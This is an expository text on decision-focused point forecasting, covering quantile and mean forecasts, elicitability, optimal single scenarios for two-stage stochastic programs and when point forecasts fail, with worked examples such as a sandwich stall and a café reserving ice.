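For every decision, the expected cost equals the cost if every quantity equaled its mean, so the same decisions minimize both over any permitted set. The decision can be a whole number, a route through a city or a portfolio under a budget. The quantities can depend on each other in any way, since the correlations drop out of the calculation. The proof requires that the decision maker commits to $w$ before learning the outcome, and that the outcome does not change which decisions are permitted.

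For example, a courier can take a motorway, which takes 30 minutes on nine days in ten and 90 minutes on the tenth, or a back road that always takes 34 minutes. The mean motorway time is 36 minutes, so a courier who wants to minimise total driving time over the year should take the back road. Comparing medians would favour the motorway, whose median time is 30 minutes. But if the courier has to deliver within 33 minutes and only cares about being on time, the motorway is better, because it succeeds on nine days in ten and the back road never does. The mean no longer gives the right answer because lateness is not linear in driving time.

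Whether a cost is linear can also depend on which quantity one forecasts. Below its maximum output, a wind turbine's power is roughly proportional to the cube of the wind speed. If the speed is equally likely to be 5 or 15 metres a second, the cube of the mean speed is 1,000, but the mean of the cubes is 1,750. A company that sells all its power at a fixed price should therefore forecast the mean power, because the power at the mean wind speed would be far too low an estimate.

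When the cost is not linear in the outcome, a single number can still be enough. Cristian and colleagues consider problems in which the decision has the same units as the outcome and the best decision under certainty is to match the outcome, as at the stall. In these problems, the forecaster has to solve the full decision problem first, but can then issue the solution as the forecast, and the plug-in decision will be the same number. This also covers the newsstand with room for only 200 copies.

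### Yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the stall's owner can hire a helper for £20 a day. The helper prevents £120 of lost profit on days with 140 customers or more and has nothing to do on other days. Demand reaches 140 with probability 0.2, so hiring saves £24 a day on average, £4 more than it costs. An owner who planned on the mean demand of 94 would never hire anyone and would miss out on that average gain of £4 a day.

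Lee gives the general rule, following work by Clive Granger, Hashem Pesaran and Mark Machina. Let $m$ be the cost of a miss, which is what the owner loses by failing to act when the event happens, and let $f$ be the cost of a false alarm. The owner should act when the probability of the event exceeds

$$\frac{f}{m + f}.$$

At the stall, a miss costs £100 (£120 of lost profit less the £20 wage) and a false alarm costs £20, so the probability threshold is 1/6. Let $Y$ be 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. The cost is linear in $Y$, so the expected cost depends only on the mean of $Y$, which is the probability of the event. The probability is therefore enough to make this decision.

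The owner could also decide from a quantile of demand alone, because the probability that demand reaches 140 is above 1/6 exactly when the 5/6-quantile is at least 140. According to *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, meteorologists kept using decision theory to evaluate forecasts while standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it.

Deciding how many sandwiches to make is a series of yes-or-no decisions, one for each sandwich, all with a threshold of 1/7. The total loss is the sum of the losses on the sandwiches the owner should have made but did not, or made but should not have. More generally, the generalized Huber loss paper credits Ehm and colleagues (2016) with showing that every loss whose best forecast is a given quantile is a weighted average of such elementary losses, and that the same is true for expectiles.

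### Which losses lead to a quantile

The weights in that average can vary without changing the best forecast. Suppose large surpluses are harder to dispose of and large shortages do more harm to the stall's reputation, so both costs double after the 100th sandwich. The ratio between the costs is still 6 to 1 for every sandwich, so the threshold is still 1/7 and the owner should still make 140.

Gneiting calls losses of this kind generalised piecewise linear. For a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and a function $g$ that never decreases, they have the form

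$$L(x, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,[g(y) - g(x)] & \text{if } x \le y, \\ (1 - \tau)\,[g(x) - g(y)] & \text{if } x \ge y. \end{cases}$$

If $g(x) = x$, this is the pinball loss. The best forecast is the $\tau$-quantile for any such $g$.

Gneiting's talk *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors* applied this to two-hour-ahead forecasts for the Stateline wind farm on the border of Washington and Oregon. Here $g$ converts wind speed to power, rising with the cube of the speed until the turbines reach their maximum. An operator who forecasts too little wind has to sell the surplus power at a loss, and one who forecasts too much has to buy the shortfall on the spot market. If each cost is constant per unit of power, the operator needs a quantile of wind speed, and the power at that speed is the same quantile of power. The power at the mean wind speed, however, is generally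 not the mean power, as the turbine with winds of 5 and 15 showed.

The converse is also true. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, reviews proofs by Thomson, Saerens and Komunjer that a loss for which the $\tau$-quantile is always the best forecast must be generalised piecewise linear, subject to mild smoothness conditions. The main step needs only a distribution with two outcomes. Suppose $Y$ is $a$ with probability $\tau$ and a larger number $b$ with probability $1 - \tau$. Every number between $a$ and $b$ is then a $\tau$-quantile, so they must all have the same expected loss, and the average slope between $a$ and $b$ must be zero:

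$$\tau\,L'(x, a) + (1 - \tau)\,L'(x, b) = 0,$$

where $L'$ is the slope with respect to $x$. Moving $a$ while holding $b$ and $x$ still cannot change $L'(x, a)$, because the other term stays the same. The slope therefore depends on the forecast and on whether the outcome is above or below it, but not on how far away the outcome is. Writing the slope as $(1 - \tau)h(x)$ when the outcome is below the forecast and $-\tau h(x)$ when it is above satisfies the equation. Adding up the slopes from $y$ to $x$ gives the generalised piecewise linear form, with $h$ as the slope of $g$.

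For any one distribution, the best forecast under almost any loss is a quantile at some level. The stall's mean of 94 is a 0.6-quantile, because demand is at most 94 with probability 0.6. But the mean can be at a different level for another distribution, so a forecaster with a squared loss cannot choose the level in advance.

Gneiting's main economic example uses the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. Since February 1996 the Bank has published a distribution each quarter as a fan chart, made of two half bell curves of different widths that meet at the most likely value. Gneiting compared several ways of reducing the one-quarter-ahead forecasts to a single number, including the mean, the mode and the quantile that matched the loss. He used both a linear $g$ and an exponential one, under which the same error gives a larger loss when inflation is high.

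Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2 per cent, with a spread of 0.3 points below it and 0.6 points above. The mean is then 2.24 per cent and the median 2.19. A pension fund that loses four times as much from forecasting too low as from forecasting too high should use the 0.8-quantile, 2.62 per cent. An organisation with the opposite costs should use the 0.2-quantile, 1.84 per cent. Replacing a linear $g$ with an exponential one would make errors at high inflation more costly, but both quantiles would stay the same. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate against common benchmarks despite large errors in recent years. Even if the Bank's whole distribution were perfect, the two organisations would need different numbers from it.

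One can also work backwards from forecasts to the costs they imply. In *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Asymmetric Loss Functions*, Guler, Ng and Xiao compared past forecasts with outcomes to estimate how lopsided the forecasters' losses were. They found that the US Federal Reserve treated overpredicting economic growth as about 1.5 times as costly as underpredicting it, which corresponds to forecasting the 0.4-quantile. For a maker of personal computers, under-forecasting was about four times as costly as over-forecasting, which corresponds to the 0.8-quantile. These ratios assume that the forecasters chose their bias, but an unintentional bias would leave the same pattern in the data.

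### Consistent scoring functions and elicitability

So far the loss has come first and the statistic has followed from it. A manager who asks a forecaster for the mean, and wants to check the answers, has to go in the other direction. Gneiting calls a loss used for this purpose a scoring function. It is consistent for a statistic if a forecaster who reports that statistic always gets the lowest expected score, whatever the distribution. In symbols, if $T(F)$ is the value of the statistic for distribution $F$, then

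$$E_F\,[S(T(F), Y)] \le E_F\,[S(x, Y)]$$

for every $F$ under consideration and every $x$. The function is strictly consistent if no other forecast does as well. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean (among distributions with a finite variance), and the pinball loss at level $\tau$ is consistent for the $\tau$-quantile.

Squared error is not the only scoring function that is consistent for the mean. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that, under mild conditions, these functions are the ones of the form

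$$S(x, y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y - x),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function, one that curves upwards or is straight. They are known as Bregman functions. The score is the gap at $y$ between the curve $\phi$ and the straight line that touches it at $x$. With $\phi(x) = x^2$, it is the squared error.

The farmer's loss also has this form, with $\phi(y)$ as the highest profit the farmer can make at price $y$. For each crop size, profit is a straight line in the price, and the maximum of these lines is a convex curve. A farmer who plants for price $x$ and sells at price $y$ earns the profit on the line that touches the curve at $x$, so the regret is the gap between the curve and that line at $y$. The same holds for any problem whose payoff is linear in the uncertain quantity, including the farm with too little land.

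A Bregman function can penalize a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. One example is the QLIKE score, $y/x - \ln(y/x) - 1$, which analysts often use when forecasting the volatility of asset prices. If the outcome $y$ is 100, a forecast $x$ of 50 scores 0.31 and a forecast of 150 scores only 0.07. The expected score is still lowest at the mean, where its slope, $1/x - E[Y]/x^2$, is zero. Unequal costs therefore do not always justify moving the forecast away from the mean.

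A statistic is elicitable if some scoring function is strictly consistent for it. The mean, quantiles and expectiles are all elicitable, under conditions that rule out ties and infinite averages. If a statistic is not elicitable, no cost function makes it always the single best number to forecast, and a score alone is not enough to judge whether someone has forecast it well.

### Variance and conditional value-at-risk

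A simple test, which Gneiting attributes to Kent Osband's 1985 thesis, can show that a statistic is not elicitable. Suppose two distributions have the same value $t$ of an elicitable statistic. Then $t$ minimizes the expected score under each of them. The expected score under any mixture of the two is a weighted average of their expected scores, so $t$ minimizes that average too, and the statistic must equal $t$ for the mixture.

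The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, fails this test. A stall that sells exactly 80 sandwiches every day has zero variance in its sales, and so does one that sells exactly 120. If a forecaster thinks a customer is equally likely to be asking about either stall, the mean is 100 and the variance is 400.

Conditional value-at-risk fails for the less obvious reason that two distributions can have the same value while their mixture has a different one. Banks use it to measure how severe their worst losses are, and at level 0.8 it is the average outcome in the highest 20 per cent of cases. Suppose demand at one stall is 40 with probability 0.8, 60 with probability 0.1 and 200 with probability 0.1, and demand at another is 100 with probability 0.8 and 130 with probability 0.2. Both have a conditional value-at-risk of 130. An equal mixture has one of 140, because its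 highest 20 per cent of cases includes the first stall's days with demand of 200 but not those with 60, along with the second stall's days with 130 and some of its days with 100. Gneiting proved the general result with distributions of this shape, and concluded that it was unclear how to compare forecasts of conditional value-at-risk.

Forecasters can get around the problem by reporting two numbers that are scored together. For the variance, they report the mean $m$ and the average squared outcome $s$, and receive the score $(m - y)^2 + (s - y^2)^2$. Each term is lowest on average when the corresponding number is right, and the variance is $s - m^2$. For the two stalls with constant sales, the right pairs are 80 and 6,400, and 120 and 14,400. The mixture's pair is 100 and 10,400, which gives the correct variance of 400.

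For conditional value-at-risk, the second number is the quantile at the same level. Ziegel, in *Point predictions and elicitability*, treats such pairs under the name of higher-order elicitability. If outcomes are always positive, one score that works for a quantile forecast $q$ and a tail average $c$ is

$$S(q, c, y) = \ln c + \frac{1}{c}\left[q + \frac{(y - q)^+}{1 - \tau}\right].$$

Let $m(q)$ be the expected value of the expression in square brackets. It is lowest when $q$ is the $\tau$-quantile, where it equals the conditional value-at-risk. For any given $q$, the expected score $\ln c + m(q)/c$ is lowest at $c = m(q)$, where it equals $\ln m(q) + 1$. Because this minimum increases with $m(q)$, the forecaster does best by reporting the $\tau$-quantile as $q$ and the conditional value-at-risk as $c$.

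For the original stall at level 0.8, the best pair is a quantile of 100 and a tail average of 170. If the forecaster wrongly reported a quantile of 80, the tail average with the lowest expected score would be 190, and the pair would still score worse than 100 and 170. The best tail average to report therefore depends on the quantile reported with it, so the score has to cover both.

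## Two-stage problems that a single scenario can solve

So far, customers who find the station stall's shelf empty have walked away. Now suppose that a café across the road will sell the owner extra sandwiches at any time of day for £3 each. Running one short then costs £2, the difference between buying a sandwich and making it, so the critical fractile falls from 6/7 to 2/3. Demand is at most 80 with probability 0.6 and at most 100 with probability 0.8, so the owner should make 100 sandwiches instead of 140 and buy any extra on busy days.

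Shapiro (2019), in *Stochastic Programming*, uses a newsvendor who can reorder at a higher price as a simple example of recourse. If a unit costs $c$ in advance and $b$ later, and each leftover costs another $k$ to hold, the best order is the demand quantile at level $(b - c)/(b + k)$. For the stall, this is $(3 - 1)/(3 + 0)$, or 2/3 again.

### Two-stage linear programs

The stall's problem is a small case of a two-stage linear program. The decision maker chooses $z$ now, then learns the uncertain quantities, and then chooses the cheapest corrections $y$:

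$$\min_{z \in Z} \; f(z) + E\,[Q(z, h)], \qquad Q(z, h) = \min_{y \ge 0} \{\, q^\top y \;:\; W y = h - T z \,\}.$$

Here $f(z)$ is the cost of the early decision, $Z$ is the set of permitted decisions and $Q$ is the recourse cost. The vector $h$ lists the requirements, such as the demand at each shop. The matrix $T$ gives the amount each early decision contributes to each requirement, $W$ gives the same for each correction, and $q$ lists the prices of the corrections.

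For the stall, $z$ is the number of sandwiches the owner makes and $h$ is the day's demand $D$. The two corrections are the number bought from the café, $y_1$, and the number thrown away, $y_2$. They must satisfy $y_1 - y_2 = D - z$, so $T = 1$ and $W = (1, -1)$. The cost of making sandwiches is $f(z) = z$, and the prices of the corrections are $q = (3, 0)$. The second price is zero because the owner has already paid for the sandwiches thrown away.

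Shapiro shows that when the uncertain quantities have a limited number of possible values, such a problem can be solved as one large linear program with a separate copy of the second stage for each scenario. But ten shops with six possible demand levels each have more than 60 million combinations of demand, and each combination needs its own copy. If a single well-chosen scenario led to the same decision, the program would need only one copy.

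### Two shops and a forecast that never comes true

Ten customers a day want a product, and they all go to the same one of two shops. Demand at the two shops is therefore (10, 0) or (0, 10), with equal probability. Each unit in stock costs £1, each customer who leaves without one costs £3, and unsold units are worthless. The shops cannot exchange stock.

An extra unit at either shop costs £1 and saves £3 on half of all days, so it is worth adding units until each shop holds 10. The best stock is therefore (10, 10), which costs £20 a day and never runs out. A manager who treats a forecast as certain will stock exactly what it predicts. Planning on the mean, (5, 5), costs £10 a day for stock and £15 for the five customers who leave without the product, or £25 in total. Planning on (10, 0) or (0, 10) also costs £25 a day on average, with £10 for stock and a £30 shortage on half of all days.

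The forecast (10, 10) leads to the best decision, even though it describes a day with 20 customers and there are never more than 10. Using either of the two possible outcomes as the forecast leads to a worse decision.

The best forecast changes if a van can carry up to four units a day from the quiet shop to the busy one, at 50p each. The best stock is then (6, 6), because the van can bring the last four units. A seventh unit at either shop would cost £1 and save an average of 25p. If the van could carry all ten units, any division of them between the shops would be optimal, including the mean and both real outcomes.

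| Forecast and stock | No van | Van carrying up to 4 | Van carrying up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | £20 | £20 | £20 |
| (6, 6) | £24 | £14 | £14 |
| (5, 5) | £25 | £15 | £12.50 |
| (10, 0) | £25 | £20 | £12.50 |

Demand has the same distribution in all three columns, and only the possible corrections differ. A forecaster who knows that distribution but nothing about the van therefore cannot tell which row to choose.

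### The one-scenario theorem

In *Forecasting Outside the Box*, Homem-de-Mello, Valencia, Lagos and Lagos prove that a class of two-stage problems has an optimal scenario, one whose plug-in decision is also optimal for the full distribution. The cost $f$ and the set $Z$ must be convex. The matrix $W$ and the prices $q$ must be fixed, so that a correction always has the same effect at the same price. The corrections must also satisfy a condition that ensures the recourse cost is always finite.

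Suppose for now that $T$ is fixed too, so that only the requirements $h$ are uncertain. If $z^*$ is an optimal decision for the full distribution, the theorem says that $z^*$ is also an optimal decision for the single scenario

$$h^* = T z^*.$$

This scenario has exactly the requirements that $z^*$ meets without corrections. For the two shops without a van, this means a demand of (10, 10).

The theorem assumes nothing about the distribution of $h$, which can be lumpy or lopsided, with components correlated in any way. The paper notes that most two-stage test problems in the literature have fixed $W$ and $q$, because their uncertainty is in demand. Problems in inventory, energy, logistics and capacity planning are typically like this. Portfolio problems are often an exception, because prices or returns are uncertain.

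### The proof

Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, in which the variables are prices. When both programs have solutions, their optimal values are equal. For the recourse cost, the dual is

$$Q(z, h) = \max_{u} \{\, (h - T z)^\top u \;:\; W^\top u \le q \,\}.$$

Each price $u_i$ is the cost of having to meet one more unit of requirement $i$. In the example without a van, each shop's price lies between 0 and 3, because a customer who leaves empty-handed costs £3 and an unsold unit costs nothing more. The theorem's remaining condition is that the set $U$ of all permitted prices is non-empty and bounded. If the shops had to serve every customer and had no way of getting more stock, the price of a shortage would have no upper limit, so the condition would fail.

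Because $U$ is bounded and has flat sides, at least one of its corners always gives the maximum. For the two shops, the corners are (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). With a stock of (5, 5) and demand of (10, 0), the maximum is at (3, 0), so the price is £3 at the busy shop and zero at the quiet one.

The prices also give the slope of the recourse cost at $z$, which is $-T^\top u$, where $u$ is the price vector that gives the maximum. For example, one more unit at the busy shop saves £3. If several corners tie, the cost has a kink at $z$, and $-T^\top u$ is a valid slope, called a subgradient, for each tied corner and for any weighted average of them.

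Averaging the slopes over all outcomes gives $-T^\top \bar{u}$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average price. Each outcome's price lies in $U$, and $U$ is convex, so $\bar{u}$ lies in $U$ as well. Let $g$ be a slope of $f$ at $z^*$. Since $z^*$ is optimal, no permitted change can lower the expected cost, so $g$ and the prices at any kinks can be chosen to satisfy

$$(g - T^\top \bar{u})^\top (z - z^*) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } Z.$$

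At the shops, $g$ is (1, 1), the cost of an extra unit in each. With a stock of (10, 10), the quiet shop's price is zero. The busy shop has exactly as much stock as it needs, so any price from 0 to 3 is valid there. Setting it to 2 makes the average price at each shop 1, equal to the cost of an extra unit, because each shop is busy half the time.

Suppose the single scenario $h^* = T z^*$ replaces the whole distribution. At $z^*$, the difference $h^* - T z^*$ is zero, so every price in $U$ gives a recourse cost of zero. The valid slopes at $z^*$ therefore include $-T^\top u$ for every $u$ in $U$. One of these is $-T^\top \bar{u}$, so the inequality still holds and $z^*$ is optimal for the single scenario.

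The critical fractile comes from the same argument with only one price. For the original stall, with no café, a lost sale costs £6 and a leftover costs £1, so the price is 6 when demand exceeds the order and −1 when it is below. The average price is zero when $6\,[1 - F(z)] = F(z)$, which gives $F(z) = 6/7$. If the owner plans for a single demand equal to that quantile, the cost falls by £6 for each sandwich made up to that demand and rises by £1 for each one beyond it, so the plan is to make exactly that many. Larger problems rarely have a formula like 6/7 for the best decision, but the scenario is found from the best decision in the same way.

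### A shorter argument

When $T$ is fixed, one can reach the same result without slopes. Suppose the manager has chosen $z$ instead of $z^*$. One way to cope with any demand is to make the corrections that close the gap between $z$ and $z^*$, and then make the corrections that would have followed $z^*$. Together these meet the requirements, and the price of a correction does not depend on how many the manager makes, so

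$$Q(z, h) \le Q(z, h^*) + Q(z^*, h).$$

Averaging over $h$, and using the fact that $z^*$ has the lowest expected cost, gives

$$f(z^*) \le f(z) + Q(z, h^*) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } Z.$$

In the single scenario, $z^*$ needs no corrections, so its whole cost is $f(z^*)$. No other decision costs less there, which makes $z^*$ optimal.

This argument does not need $f$ or $Z$ to be convex, so it also covers decisions that come in whole numbers. Suppose the two shops, without a van, have to order in crates of four. Two crates cost a shop £8 plus an average of £3 in shortages, and three crates cost £12, so the best stock is 8 at each shop, for a total of £22 a day. A forecast of 8 at each shop leads to this stock. A forecast of 10, which was best when the shops could order any amount, now leads the manager to buy a third crate for each shop, because the crate costs £4 and turning away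 two of the 10 forecast customers would cost £6. This raises the total to £24 a day.

### When the effect of the early decision is uncertain

The 2024 version of *Forecasting Outside the Box* also allows $T$ to be random. It uses the scenario $T^* = E[T]$ and $h^* = T^* z^*$, but this construction can fail.

Suppose a village needs 10 units of power by night and none by day, and each missing unit costs £3. A solar panel costs 90p and supplies one unit by day only. A wind turbine costs £1 and, because of the local winds, supplies one unit by night only. If day and night are equally likely, the best plan is 10 turbines, at a cost of £10. In the mean scenario, each panel or turbine supplies half a unit at all times, and the village needs 5 units. The cheapest plan for that scenario is 10 panels for £9, which leaves the village without power at night and brings the average cost to £24.

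The proof fails at the step that averages the slopes. Power is expensive exactly when the turbines run, so the average of $T^\top u$ is not the product of the average $T$ and the average price. Planning for an ordinary night leads to the optimal 10 turbines, so an optimal scenario exists, but the formula does not find it. *Application-Driven Optimal Pointwise Forecasts for a Class of Two-Stage Stochastic Programs* (Homem-de-Mello, Lagos and colleagues, 2025) states the result only for problems where all the uncertainty is in $h$.

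### Finding the scenario

The theorem proves that the scenario exists but does not give a quick way to find it. The formula for $h^*$ contains $z^*$, so anyone who can use it already knows the best decision and does not need a forecast. *Forecasting Outside the Box* acknowledges that generating the scenario this way is as hard as solving the original problem.

*On the complexity of two-stage stochastic linear optimization with small second stage* (2026) notes that the original problem remains #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, even if the second stage has only one constraint and two variables. The stall's second stage is that small. The difficulty comes from the number of possible outcomes, which can be very large when, for example, demand is the sum of many separate customers' orders. If there are few enough outcomes to list, a computer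 can solve the problem efficiently.

The theorem is more useful to someone who has past data but no distribution. It implies that a model producing only point forecasts can, in principle, lead to the best decision. The paper's method for fitting such a model relies on this.

### Ties

By the theorem, $z^*$ is an optimal decision for the single scenario, but there may be others. *Forecasting Outside the Box* therefore adds the condition that the one-scenario problem has a unique solution, which must then be $z^*$. A strictly convex $f$, which curves upwards everywhere, guarantees uniqueness, and a linear cost can be made strictly convex by adding a small curved term.

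With a fixed $T$, ties in the scenario $T z^*$ are harmless. If another decision $z$ ties with $z^*$ in that scenario, then $f(z) + Q(z, h^*) = f(z^*)$, and by the inequality from the shorter argument, $z$ costs no more than $z^*$ under the full distribution. Ties in other scenarios can be expensive. Suppose a free delivery van passes the first shop on its way to the second, so stock can move in that direction only. The best plan is to keep all 10 units at the first shop, for £10 a day. This plan is optimal for a forecast of (0, 10), but so is keeping all 10 units at the second shop, which really costs £25, and planning software could return either.

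### Scenarios that contradict themselves

The formula $T z^*$ sets each requirement separately, so it can break a relationship that always holds between them. *Forecasting Outside the Box* illustrates this by adding to the newsvendor problem a rule that stock must be at least twice demand, with a high penalty for breaking it.

A clinic will see either 40 or 100 patients, with equal probability. Each leftover dose costs £1, each patient without a dose costs £6, and the clinic pays a £3 fine for each dose by which its stock falls short of twice the number of patients. The best stock is 200 doses. Demand is used to calculate the leftovers, the shortage and the fine, where it is doubled. The formula sets demand to 200 in the leftovers and the shortage, and doubled demand to 200 in the fine, so the scenario has 200 patients in the first two places and 100 in the third.

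Solving the problem for this contradictory scenario still gives 200 doses. In this case, an ordinary forecast of 100 patients avoids the contradiction and also gives 200 doses. In general, though, a consistent scenario is not guaranteed to work.

Some entries of $h$, such as the capacity of a van, may not be uncertain at all. Schutte, Veviurko and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Decision Proxies for Decision-Focused Learning*, point out that the proof lets the scenario change every entry, and that an optimal scenario may not exist if some entries have to keep their real values. For the two shops with the small van, the formula gives a demand of (6, 6) and a van that can carry nothing. Restoring the van's real capacity does not change the plan, because stocking a unit where demand is forecast is cheaper than stocking it elsewhere and moving it.

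In one test problem in *Forecasting Outside the Box*, the scenario that leads to the right production is not a forecast of demand. A firm produces goods at 5 warehouses before it knows the demand at 12 locations, and can make more at the last minute at a higher cost. Early production does not appear in the constraints that describe demand, so the paper's formula for the scenario sets demand to zero at all 12 locations. Instead, it removes from each warehouse exactly the amount that the best plan would store there. Some list of 12 demands may lead to the same production, but the paper's theorem does not guarantee it.

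### Decisions in the same units as the outcome

Cristian and colleagues call a cost a loss-type objective if the best decision is to match a known outcome, as at the stall. For such a cost, the forecaster can issue the decision $d$ with the lowest expected cost as the forecast, because anyone who treats $d$ as certain will choose $d$. This result doesn't use prices or slopes and holds for any loss-type cost, so it covers the two shops, with or without a van. Their examples also include the newsvendor with several locations that can fill each other's orders. The clinic's problem is not loss-type, because the best stock for 100 patients is 200 doses.

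Schutte and colleagues give a broader condition. If every permitted decision is the plug-in decision for some scenario, then the optimal decision is too, and the forecaster can issue that scenario. The clinic does meet this condition, because any stock of doses is the right one for half as many patients.

A point forecast is also much smaller than a distribution. For ten shops with six demand levels each, a point forecast has ten numbers, while a full distribution has a probability for each of more than 60 million combinations of demand. Cristian and colleagues consider this a major advantage, because a model has to learn far fewer parameters to produce a point forecast.

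### In what sense it is still a forecast

The forecast (10, 10) for the two shops is a valid point forecast even though it has a probability of zero. The mean, (5, 5), also has a probability of zero, as does the baker's mean of 12 loaves. A point forecast is a statistic of the predictive distribution, and so is an optimal scenario once the costs and the possible corrections are given.

The scenario should change when the forecaster learns something new. Suppose the shops have no van, and the weather indicates which one will be busy. A unit at a shop costs £1 and saves £3 if the shop is busy, so it is worth stocking if the shop has more than a 1/3 chance of being busy. If the first shop has a 50 per cent chance, the best forecast is (10, 10). If rain raises its chance to 90 per cent, the best forecast is (10, 0), and the expected cost falls from £20 to £13. The mean would move from (5, 5)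 to (9, 1), and stocking those amounts would have an expected cost of £15.40.

The jump from (10, 10) to (10, 0) happens when the second shop's chance of being busy falls to 1/3, where every stock from 0 to 10 at that shop costs the same. *Forecasting Outside the Box* shows that the scenario changes smoothly with the observable information if the distribution does too and there is only one best decision at each point. Smoothness matters for estimation because many forecasting models can only represent smooth relationships.

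Electricity operators already use a forecast of this kind when they add a rule-of-thumb bias to a point forecast of load before scheduling power stations. According to the paper, the theorem supports this practice, provided the bias is right. The best bias depends on the costs and on the corrections available, so it has to change when a cheaper source of reserve power becomes available, even if the distribution of load stays the same.

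More than one scenario can be optimal. If each shop had room for only 10 units, forecasts of (12, 15) or (40, 40) would lead to the same stock as (10, 10) and cost the same. The forecaster could not tell from past costs alone which one they should have issued.

As at the stall, the plan's projected cost is unreliable. With the small van and a forecast of (6, 6), the projected cost is £12 a day because the van is never needed in the single scenario, but the shops spend £14 a day.

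## Problems that no point forecast can solve

An outdoor café will need 10 kilos of ice tomorrow if the day is hot, and the probability of a hot day is one half. Ice costs £1 a kilo today and £2 a kilo tomorrow, and any unused ice will melt. The supplier also takes reservations, which cost 20p a kilo today and another 90p for each kilo the café collects tomorrow.

Buying the ice today costs £10 whatever the weather. Waiting costs £20 on a hot day and nothing on a cool one, so it also averages £10. Reserving costs £2 today and another £9 on a hot day, which averages £6.50, so it is the best decision.

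A café that plans on a point forecast never reserves, because a kilo it is sure to need costs 10p less to buy today than to reserve. If it treats a demand of 10 kilos as certain, buying today costs £10 and reserving costs £11. If it treats zero demand as certain, reserving wastes £2. A forecast of 5 kilos, the mean, leads the café to buy 5 kilos today and another 5 on hot days, which also costs £10 on average.

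Reserving is the best decision when the chance of a hot day is between 2/11 and 8/9 (about 18 and 89 per cent). Outside that range, a forecast of zero or 10 kilos leads to the best decision.

The loss can be much larger than £3.50. Suppose a clinic needs 10 kilos of ice only if its fridge fails, which happens one day in 1,000, and each missing kilo then spoils £1,000 of vaccine. Buying the ice every day costs £10 a day, and never buying it costs the same on average. If a reservation costs 1p a kilo plus £1 for each kilo collected, reserving 10 kilos every day costs 11p a day on average. Any point forecast of demand leads to an average cost of at least £10 a day. *Reduced Cost-Based Variable Fixing in Two-Stage Stochastic Programming* treats it as known that single-point forecasts can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions.

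### Three costs to compare

The café loses money because it plans on a single number, while the station stall loses money only if it picks the wrong number. To tell these losses apart, one can compare three expected costs. As before, $C(w, y)$ is the cost of decision $w$ when the outcome is $y$, and $w(x)$ is the plug-in decision for forecast $x$. Then

$$\min_{w}\, E\,[C(w, Y)] \;\le\; \min_{x}\, E\,[C(w(x), Y)] \;\le\; E\,[C(w(E[Y]), Y)].$$

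The true optimum is the lowest expected cost of any permitted decision. The lowest expected cost that any point forecast can lead to cannot be below this optimum, because every plug-in decision is also a permitted decision. Planning on the mean cannot have a lower expected cost than planning on the best point forecast, because the mean is one of the forecasts available.

The difference between the right and left costs is the value of the stochastic solution, the amount a planner saves by using the whole distribution instead of its mean. *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs* (Birge, 1982) introduced it for two-stage problems. Schutte and colleagues extend it to forecasts that use observable information, such as the weather, and point out that the ordering of the two costs holds separately for each thing the forecaster might observe.

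The value of the stochastic solution is £26.80 a day for the stall and £3.50 for the café. Forecasting the 6/7-quantile recovers all of the stall's value, but no demand forecast recovers any of the café's.

### The domination criterion

Schutte and colleagues call a decision dominated if, in every scenario, some other decision costs less, though not necessarily the same one each time. For the café, reserving is dominated because buying costs less if demand is 10 kilos and doing nothing costs less if demand is zero. Schutte and colleagues prove that point forecasts fail exactly when the optimal decision is dominated.

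If the optimal decision is dominated, it is not the cheapest decision in any scenario, so no point forecast leads to it. If the optimum is also unique, every plug-in decision costs more on average. Conversely, suppose that even the best point forecast leads to a higher average cost than the optimum. Then the optimal decision is not the plug-in decision for any scenario, so in each scenario the plug-in decision costs less than the optimal one.

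"Every scenario" here means every forecast that the forecaster could issue, including impossible ones. In the example of the two shops without a van, all ten customers go to one shop or the other, so on every real day either (10, 0) or (0, 10) is cheaper than a stock of (10, 10). But (10, 10) is the cheapest stock for the impossible forecast of (10, 10), so it is not dominated and a point forecast can lead to it. No point forecast can lead the café to reserve, because some other choice is cheaper at every level of demand.

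A dominated decision is a problem only if it is optimal. If the chance of a hot day were 10 per cent, reserving would still be dominated, but waiting would be the best decision, with an average cost of £2 compared with £2.90 for reserving.

Forecasting an outcome that cannot happen sometimes recovers part of the loss. In an example from Schutte and colleagues, a buyer is equally likely to need one each of two parts or neither. Each part costs 4 on its own, and the buyer can return it for 3. A pack of both costs 7 and cannot be returned. Parts bought later cost 7 each. The best decision is to buy the parts separately and return them if they aren't needed, at an average cost of 5. No forecast in whole parts leads to that decision, because a buyer certain to need both would choose the cheaper pack. Forecasting a need for both parts costs 7 on average, as does forecasting a need for neither.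 Forecasting a need for only one, which never happens, costs 6 on average.

### Shares and a bank account

In the main example from Schutte and colleagues, adapted from a book by Kibzun and Kan, a saver divides money each year between shares and a bank account that pays 5 per cent. The return on the shares, $R$, is equally likely to be anything from a loss of 100 per cent to a gain of 170 per cent, with a mean gain of 35 per cent.

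The saver wants the money to grow over many years. Each year's result multiplies the last one, so a loss of 80 per cent followed by a gain of 80 per cent leaves only 36 per cent of the money. Long-run growth therefore depends on the average logarithm of the yearly multiplier. If $w$ is the fraction in the bank, the saver solves

$$\max_{0 \le w \le 1} \; E\,[\ln(1 + 0.05\,w + R\,(1 - w))].$$

The best fraction is about 46.5 per cent, at which the money grows by about 13.2 per cent a year in the long run. Keeping everything in the bank gives growth of 5 per cent a year. Keeping everything in shares gives an average logarithm of $\ln 2.7 - 1$, or about −0.007, so the money shrinks by about 0.7 per cent a year.

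A saver who treats a single return as certain puts everything in shares if the forecast is above 5 per cent and everything in the bank if it is below. The mean of 35 per cent therefore leads to the worst result of the three. The best point forecast is any number below 5 per cent, such as zero, which keeps the saver out of shares.

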